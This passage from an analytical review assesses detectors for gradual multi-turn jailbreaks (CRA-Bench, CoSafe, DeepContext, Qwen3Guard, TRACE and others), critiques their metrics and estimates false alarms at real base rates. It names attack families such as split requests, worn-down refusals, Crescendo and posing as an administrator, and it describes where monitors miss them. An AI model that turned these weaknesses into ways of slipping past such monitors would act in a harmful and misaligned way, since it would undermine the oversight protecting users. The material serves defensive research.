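The fits are weak evidence of a restoring force. Even if D were pure noise around a fixed level, a high value would usually be followed by a fall, and b would be about −1. Three of the six fitted values are within 0.05 of that. For the 8B model with reminders, b is −2.44. Under the fitted equation, each deviation from equilibrium would then be 1.44 times as large as the one before and in the opposite direction, so the divergence would swing further and further from equilibrium. An eight-turn conversation also has only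 seven changes to fit. The observation that divergence stayed within a band is more convincing than the theory, but it covers only short conversations and is little evidence of whether they approached anything harmful.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They embedded every reply and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which left mostly style and framing. When both debaters were copies of the same model, the conversations began in a shared region and drifted towards one characteristic of that model.

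One of their statistics is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and Ko and Geiping take values above 1 as a sign of separation. But that average includes the spread of both sets, so the ratio can't fall below 1 even if the sets overlap completely. The repeat runs are better evidence. Conversations ended in similar regions with three different random seeds, and the models still separated when both debaters had a neutral role instead of opposing ones.

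When different models debated each other, their replies usually moved closer together. On average, their final replies were 23.6% closer than the replies each model gave when debating a copy of itself, but the figure ranged from −1.3% to 68.0% across 17 pairs. Even without an attack, then, a model's replies can move far from the opening because of its own habits or its partner's style. A company that replaces the model in its product may need to recalibrate its monitor.

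A drift threshold based on simulated users could produce many false alarms with real users, because human conversations may move further from their starting points. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran groups of three model instances for 1,000 rounds without giving them a topic. The text from the last 500 rounds had an average cosine distance of only 0.192 from the first ten rounds. When they matched model conversations with Reddit discussions by topic and length, the human discussions moved further from their starting points, by 0.14 on average. The exact distances don't transfer to single messages, because each embedding covered ten rounds of text.

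The model conversations moved quickly at first and then slowed down. A semantic progression may last only five rounds, so it falls within the period when harmless conversations also move fastest.

Drift varies by subject as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model's internal state is from that of its usual assistant character. Conversations about therapy and philosophy drifted most often, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. Some writing conversations began far from the assistant character and moved back towards it. A monitor calibrated on coding help could wrongly flag many people talking about their feelings.

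### Testing a detector

To test a detector, Mishra and colleagues give each session the highest score it reached at any turn. Session AUROC is the AUROC of these scores. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless sessions score 0.5 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair an attack with a harmless session, and the attack has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Using the highest score to rate a whole conversation makes long conversations more likely to rate high, because they have more turns. In DeepContext's test set, attacks had a median of seven turns and harmless conversations a median of four, so length could explain some of the apparent performance of any detector tested this way.

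The result also depends on what counts as an attack. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label every attempt as a jailbreak, while others label only the successful ones. If a dataset labels failed attempts as safe, correctly detecting one counts as a false positive.

AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but a product has to use one. Mishra and colleagues choose the threshold that catches 90% of attacks in a validation set, then report the share of harmless test sessions that exceed it, called the false-positive rate at 90% recall. It is often more practical to limit the false-positive rate first and then measure how much real drift is detected, because a company has plenty of ordinary conversations and few confirmed attacks. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* picks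 the most sensitive threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below a set limit on data without any drift.

Neither figure shows whether the alarm came in time. Researchers measure an alarm's timing in turns, but they count from different points. Suppose that in an eight-turn attack, the suspicious pattern begins at turn 3, the detector raises an alarm at turn 5, and the model gives its first harmful reply at turn 7.

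| What the measure counts | Used by | Result | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns from the start to the alarm | Albrethsen and colleagues | 5 | Lower |
| Turns from the alarm to the first harmful reply | Yan and colleagues | 2 | Higher |
| Turns from the alarm to the end of the session | Mishra and colleagues, in their results | 3 | Higher |
| Turns from the alarm to the start of the pattern | Mishra and colleagues, in their definition | −2 | Higher |

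Detection lead, the measure used by Yan and colleagues, is the most useful of these because it compares when the alarm is raised with when the harm occurs. Their detector runs before the model replies, so even a lead of zero leaves time to block the harmful reply. A detector that reads the reply first would need a lead of at least one, unless the product holds back each reply until it is checked.

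Averages of this kind can also make a detector look faster because it misses attacks. For example, detector A might catch only two of ten attacks, both at turn 2, while detector B catches the same two at turn 2 and the other eight at turn 6. A's average is 2 turns and B's is 5.2, so A looks faster, although B did at least as well on every attack. Albrethsen and colleagues found this pattern in their comparison, where the detector with the fastest average caught only 36% of attacks.

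*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studies alarms within single replies, distinguishes the detection rate, the share of failures that triggered any alarm, from the early-warning rate, the share of those alarms that came before the failure began. A detector with a 50% detection rate and a 60% early-warning rate gives advance warning of only 30% of all failures. The equivalent of that 30% for conversations is the share of all attacks flagged in time to stop the first harmful reply, which means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

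## How well do conversation-level detectors work?

Detectors that track whole conversations have scored anywhere from worse than guessing to perfect. Much of that range comes from differences in the test conversations, especially the harmless ones, so a detector's score means little without a description of the test set.

### CRA-Bench: attacks with harmless twins

In the CRA-Bench dataset, Mishra and colleagues matched each of 600 eight-turn attacks with a harmless session of the same length and topic, called a benign twin. The attacks belong to three families: splitting a forbidden request into parts, wearing down refusals, and collecting facts about a target until they add up to a profile. The researchers trained on 720 sessions, set thresholds on another 240 and tested on the remaining 240.

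| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the opening | 0.553 | 66.7% |
| Weighted sum of distance, disclosures and declining refusals | 0.598 | 66.7% |
| Small network with no memory of earlier turns | 0.787 | 60.8% |
| Recurrent network | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole transcript | 1.000 | 0.0% |

Distance from the opening does little better than guessing overall, but its results vary widely by attack family. Its AUROC was 0.992 for split requests and 1.000 for worn-down refusals, but 0.000 for collected facts, where every benign twin scored higher than every attack.

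The topics match less closely in that family. The harmless sessions discuss historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the attacks use invented names. Mishra and colleagues attribute the weighted sum's poor result there to the names, because one of its signals counts the people and places that a reply mentions. That can't explain the 0.000 for distance from the opening, which doesn't count names. Distance still separates the two groups perfectly, but in reverse, so flipping the sign of the score would turn 0.000 into 1.000. Most likely, the templates for the harmless sessions move further from their openings than the attack templates do, and there is no reason to expect the same difference in real conversations.

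The recurrent network probably benefited from the templates too. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each of 75 template sentences, then repeated the whole procedure, including training, with the more varied text. The network's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 42.5%. On split requests its AUROC was 0.417, worse than guessing.

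Mishra and colleagues also trained a variant that penalises the network for encoding which family a session belongs to. It scored 0.919 on both versions, which they take as evidence that paraphrasing doesn't affect it. But the scores match partly by luck, since between the two versions its AUROC rose from 0.534 to 0.735 on split requests and fell from 1.000 to 0.979 on collected facts.

Unfamiliar attacks are harder to detect. When the original network was trained on two attack families and tested on the third, it scored 1.000 on worn-down refusals, 0.447 on split requests and 0.000 on collected facts. On the paraphrased data, training on four families instead of two raised the average score for an unseen family from 0.384 to 0.628. That is still poor, and Mishra and colleagues don't recommend the network for kinds of attack it hasn't been trained on.

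The four-family figure comes from a larger set of 2,000 sessions, which adds attacks that use role-play or hide a harmful request among long harmless messages. On this set, the researchers searched for the best weights for the simple sum. The best mix gave 0.95 to declining refusals, 0.05 to disclosures and 0 to distance from the opening. It reached an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.523 for the default weights, which give distance 0.35. Distance separated some families well, with 0.999 on split requests, but it scored only 0.204 on collected facts, and the same weight has to be used for all five families. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a drift monitor aimed at one attack detected 76% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate, though adaptive users can weaken it.

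GPT-4o-mini's perfect score suggests that the benchmark is easy for a model that reads the text. Two small guardrail models that were not trained on CRA-Bench, Llama Guard 3 1B and Qwen3Guard 0.6B, also scored 0.996 and 0.992 on the larger set. The recurrent network's task is harder because it receives only eight numbers per turn.

Mishra and colleagues rule out GPT-4o-mini for practical use because of cost, delay and privacy. Cost is less of an obstacle than they suggest, since a million sessions would cost about $300 at their estimate of $0.0003 per session. The delay of one to three seconds is a better objection, and so is the fact that they got only one verdict per session, after it had ended. Running the model after every turn would give earlier warnings but cost several times as much.

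### A dataset that message counts can solve

The same researchers tested their detectors on 1,800 conversations from CoSafe, an older multi-turn safety dataset. All 750 gradual attacks have three user messages, and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one. Counting user messages alone therefore gives an AUROC of exactly 1.000.

Distance from the opening also scores 1.000 for much the same reason, since a conversation with one message can't move away from its opening. The weighted sum scores 0.9999. Mishra and colleagues recognised the flaw and treat these results only as a diagnostic.

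Another problem is that many of the comparison conversations are direct attacks. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on CoSafe was only 0.659, probably because it also gave high scores to these direct attacks, which count as negatives in the dataset.

The weighted sum's AUROC fell from 0.9999 to 0.083 when the researchers swapped the comparison group for 132 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share. These conversations also had three user messages each. The AUROC fell because the harmless users changed the subject more than the attackers did. A threshold chosen on CoSafe also flagged all 120 conversations in an early sample of ordinary multi-turn chats.

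### Thresholds that don't travel

A detector trained on synthetic sessions can still distinguish human-written attacks from harmless conversations well. Mishra and colleagues' recurrent network achieved an AUROC of 0.919 on the 750 CoSafe attacks and 222 three-message ShareGPT conversations, none of which it had seen in training. The attacks and the harmless conversations come from different collections, so some of that score may reflect differences in style.

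The bigger problem was the threshold, which was chosen on synthetic sessions and caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. The network ranked most of the human-written attacks above most harmless conversations, but it scored nearly all of these attacks lower than the synthetic ones.

Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on harmless conversations instead. They used 1,000 from ShareGPT and report that one version of the network, at a threshold of 0.492, flagged none of these and caught every attack in the CRA-Bench test set. But at 0.476, the same network flagged every ShareGPT conversation. The ShareGPT scores must therefore all lie in a band less than 0.02 wide, so a slight shift in how users write could push many harmless conversations above the threshold.

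The recall figures for the two thresholds also conflict. The paper gives 90% at 0.476 and 100% at 0.492, but raising a threshold can't catch more attacks. The 90% may be the researchers' target rather than a measured result.

### DeepContext

In February 2026 the security company Highflame published results for its recurrent detector, DeepContext. Albrethsen and colleagues tested it on 210 attacks from six collections and 800 harmless conversations from four. They rank detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of attacks caught):

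F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

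Flagging every conversation would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.21 and an F1 of 0.34, and the last product in the table had a lower F1 than that. DeepContext's figures imply that it caught about 174 attacks and flagged about 28 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of roughly 3.5%.

DeepContext's lead is too large to be due to chance. With 210 attacks, its recall has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and its nearest rivals are more than 20 points behind. But DeepContext had an advantage because its training data included other conversations from two collections that supplied 70 of the 210 test attacks and one that supplied 200 of the 800 harmless test conversations. The researchers kept the test conversations out of training, but a network can still learn a collection's style. Separate results for the collections not used in its training would be more convincing.

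The harmless conversations are mostly general chat, tool use and instruction-following. They are a demanding test for filters that react to technical language, but a weak test of the hardest case, in which a harmless user keeps asking about a dangerous subject.

One of the paper's examples shows how labelling whole conversations can make an early alarm look more accurate than it is. A user at a public hacking event asks a chatbot what it has recently learned about a politician, then who counts as an authorised party, and then "Who do you think I am?" DeepContext blocks the conversation at that point with a score of 0.541, although plenty of harmless users could ask the same question. The alarm counts as a success because the user later poses as an administrator and the whole conversation is labelled "attack".

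Albrethsen and colleagues also compared how well four language models detected attacks when they read the whole conversation or only the last five turns. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | Whole conversation | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the detectors did better with the full history, and three did worse. The researchers suggest that harmless early turns dilute the evidence of an attack. If so, recall should fall as the history gets longer. A drop in F1 alone can't confirm this, because extra false alarms could also lower F1.

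### Why did Qwen3Guard do so well in one study and so badly in another?

Qwen3Guard caught only 36% of the attacks in the DeepContext study. In the test by Mishra and colleagues on human-written attacks, a much smaller version had an AUROC of 0.997. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Mishra and colleagues | Albrethsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
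| Attacks | 750 from CoSafe, with three user messages each | 210 from six collections, with a median of seven turns |
| Harmless conversations | 222 from ShareGPT, without unsafe keywords | 800 from four collections |
| Result | AUROC 0.997 | Recall 0.36, precision 0.84 |

Size is an unlikely explanation. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports similar average F1 scores for the two versions when classifying English prompts, 90.0 out of 100 for the larger and 88.1 for the smaller. The 8B version isn't generally weak either, since Albrethsen and colleagues found that it caught 95% of harmful requests in JailbreakBench, where each request is a single message.

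The choice of measure probably matters more. Even a detector with a perfect AUROC has low recall if most attacks score below its cut-off.

Qwen3Guard also labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. A strict setting counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose one counts it as safe. Which setting scores higher depends on the prompts: the 8B version's F1 is 91.4 with the strict setting and 76.0 with the loose one on one set, but 68.9 and 82.8 on another. Albrethsen and colleagues don't specify which setting they used, but high precision with low recall is consistent with the loose one.

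The attacks also differ. Those in CoSafe rely on later messages that refer to earlier ones, for example with the word "it", and a model that reads all three messages can often work out what "it" means. The DeepContext attacks are longer and more varied. Some, like the conversation with the false administrator, may contain nothing for most of their length that Qwen3Guard's policy forbids. Qwen3Guard judges the latest message or reply in context, whereas the test measures whether it can recognize that the conversation as a whole is an attack.

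The AUROC of 0.997 also needs checking. Mishra and colleagues report that, at a threshold that catches 90% of the attacks, Qwen3Guard flagged every harmless conversation. If so, at least a tenth of the attacks would score no higher than the lowest-scoring harmless conversation, and the AUROC could be at most 0.95. Rounding might explain the conflict. In another of their tests, a detector ranked the sessions perfectly, but nearly all its scores were close to 1 and the threshold failed to separate them.

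Neither result therefore settles how well Qwen3Guard detects gradual attacks. Running both model sizes on both datasets, in strict and loose mode, would show which difference matters most.

### Synthetic harmless conversations make a detector look better

The clearest evidence that harmless conversations can determine a test's result comes from *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, a September 2026 test of gradient-based detection. Its detector scores groups of one or more consecutive user messages and assigns the highest score to the whole conversation.

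Using groups of three messages on Llama 3.1 8B, the detector separated 537 human-written attacks from 183 synthetic harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC was 0.76 when the attacks were compared with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. The threshold performed much worse on the real conversations, flagging 90.9% of them compared with 8.7% of the synthetic ones.

Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so a few of these false alarms may be correct detections, but that can't account for nine conversations in ten. The synthetic conversations were also mostly two messages long, which favours a detector that keeps the highest score.

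Matching length and topic doesn't remove every problem. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation for each attack, on the same topic and with a similar number of turns. They argue that the two groups then differ only in how the conversation develops, but they may also differ in writing style, because other models wrote the attacks. They also regenerated any harmless conversation in which at least one of three classifiers flagged a turn. This keeps mislabelled examples out of the test, but it also removes harmless conversations that look suspicious, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

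*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, by contrast, uses a benchmark of 14,038 conversations that includes harmless ones designed to resemble attacks, with growing complexity, changes of topic and many turns. These harmless conversations are still synthetic, but they are a good test of whether a detector mistakes such features for signs of an attack.

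### Whether more history helps

In the gradient test, adding history made detection worse on Llama. Against the real conversations, AUROC was 0.810 when scoring single messages, 0.736 for groups of seven, and 0.738 for the whole history. The best setting caught only 51% of attacks at a 10% false-positive rate. The paper attributes the decline to dilution, as Albrethsen and colleagues do.

On another model, Qwen2.5 7B, the order reversed. The whole history scored highest, at 0.591, and single messages scored 0.561. Both figures are close to guessing, so the reversal is weak evidence that history helps, but it does count against dilution as a general rule.

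Qiu and Li found a clearer benefit. Their detector flags a conversation if any turn crosses the threshold. When it scored each user message alone, it flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. With all the earlier user messages included, it flagged 22.0% and missed 4.2%. The percentages fit a test set of 82 harmless and 142 harmful conversations, which would mean 24 fewer false alarms but only three more attacks caught.

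A baseline classifier in the same test flagged every conversation, with or without the history. Its recall was therefore perfect, and its accuracy was 63.4%, the share of conversations that were harmful.

Conversation history probably helps a detector when a later message depends on earlier ones for its meaning, as in Qiu and Li's coded attacks, but it can hurt when the detector blends one suspicious message with many ordinary ones.

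Gradual attacks are also hard to detect. The gradient test included 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the study's closest attacks to semantic progression. Scoring single messages gave an AUROC of 0.502, no better than guessing. Scoring groups of three messages gave 0.305, so the attacks generally scored as safer than real harmless conversations. Llama Guard 3 did even worse on groups of three, at 0.148.

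Both detectors read only the user's messages so that they can act before the model writes anything. But in Crescendo the harmful material usually appears in the model's replies, and the results show how much evidence the detectors miss by not reading them. The results also show that success against human-written attacks, many of which contain more obvious warning signs, doesn't carry over to gradual ones.

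### Training the model to assess the conversation

Instead of adding a separate detector, developers can train the dialogue model to look for manipulation before it replies. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tried this in August with Llama 3.1 8B. At each turn, the model first writes a short assessment:

- which of 11 signs of manipulation are present, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority
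- how plausible a harmless and a hostile reading of the conversation are, each on a scale from 1 to 10
- an overall risk score from 1 to 5.

The risk score determines whether the model answers normally, answers cautiously or declines. Scoring both readings is meant to stop the model from refusing just because the subject is sensitive.

The training data came from 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The researchers first trained the model to imitate assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rewarded it for accurate scores, correct signs and suitable replies.

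| Model | Average attack success rate over seven methods | Full answers to harmless but sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| With Llama Guard 3 adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR, the strongest rival defence | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

The gains extended to two attack methods that weren't in the training data. The attack success rate fell from 80.8% to 20.0% for Foot-in-the-Door and from 48.3% to 19.2% for the other. STAIR did better than TRACE only against Crescendo, with a success rate of 10.0% compared with 14.2%. The same training also reduced the average success rate on Qwen3 8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

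TRACE avoids the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness better than competing methods. But the helpfulness tests used single prompts, so they don't show how often the model would refuse a harmless user after ten questions about a sensitive subject.

In attacks, the model flagged at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, while the rate in harmless conversations stayed near zero. Part of that rise comes from selection, because in at least two of the attack methods a conversation ends as soon as the attack succeeds. The conversations that reach turn seven are therefore disproportionately those in which the model had already flagged signs of manipulation.

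These results can't be converted into a recall figure, because TRACE both detects an attack and decides how to answer it. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the format of the written assessment could try to manipulate it. The assessment also adds computing time, with an average of 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 in attacks.

### A million sessions

Attacks are much rarer in real use than in a test set. Suppose 100 of every million sessions are attacks, and a detector has DeepContext's recall of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 1%.

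| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 83 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flag in 120 is correct. The 3.5% false-positive rate implied by DeepContext's results would produce about 35,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, and only about one flag in 420 would be correct. DeepContext's precision of 0.86 comes from a test in which a fifth of the conversations were attacks.

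The rate of attacks is unknown and surely varies between products. If 1% of sessions were attacks, the same detector would flag 8,300 sessions correctly and 9,900 wrongly, which a company could handle much more easily.

For half of the flags to be right at the original rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 12,000 harmless sessions. The tests described here are far too small to show that. If a detector raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless sessions, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false flags per million harmless sessions. Showing that the rate is below one in 12,000 would take about 36,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

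A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. At the price Mishra and colleagues give, GPT-4o-mini could check all 10,083 flagged transcripts for about $3. If it kept 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 75 attacks and 100 harmless sessions would remain, few enough for people to review. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and a harmless conversation that one model flags as an attack may well be flagged by the next.

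Reviewers also need to know why a detector flagged a session, and a single risk score doesn't explain that. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses forbidden patterns as ten explicit rules about 15 kinds of observable fact, such as whether the user has stated a harmful goal or the model has given procedural detail. Each alarm identifies the rule, the turns and the evidence. Every rule requires substantive help from the model, so a suspicious message can't trigger an alarm by itself. The system can still intervene before the user sees a harmful reply by holding each reply until it has checked the rules.
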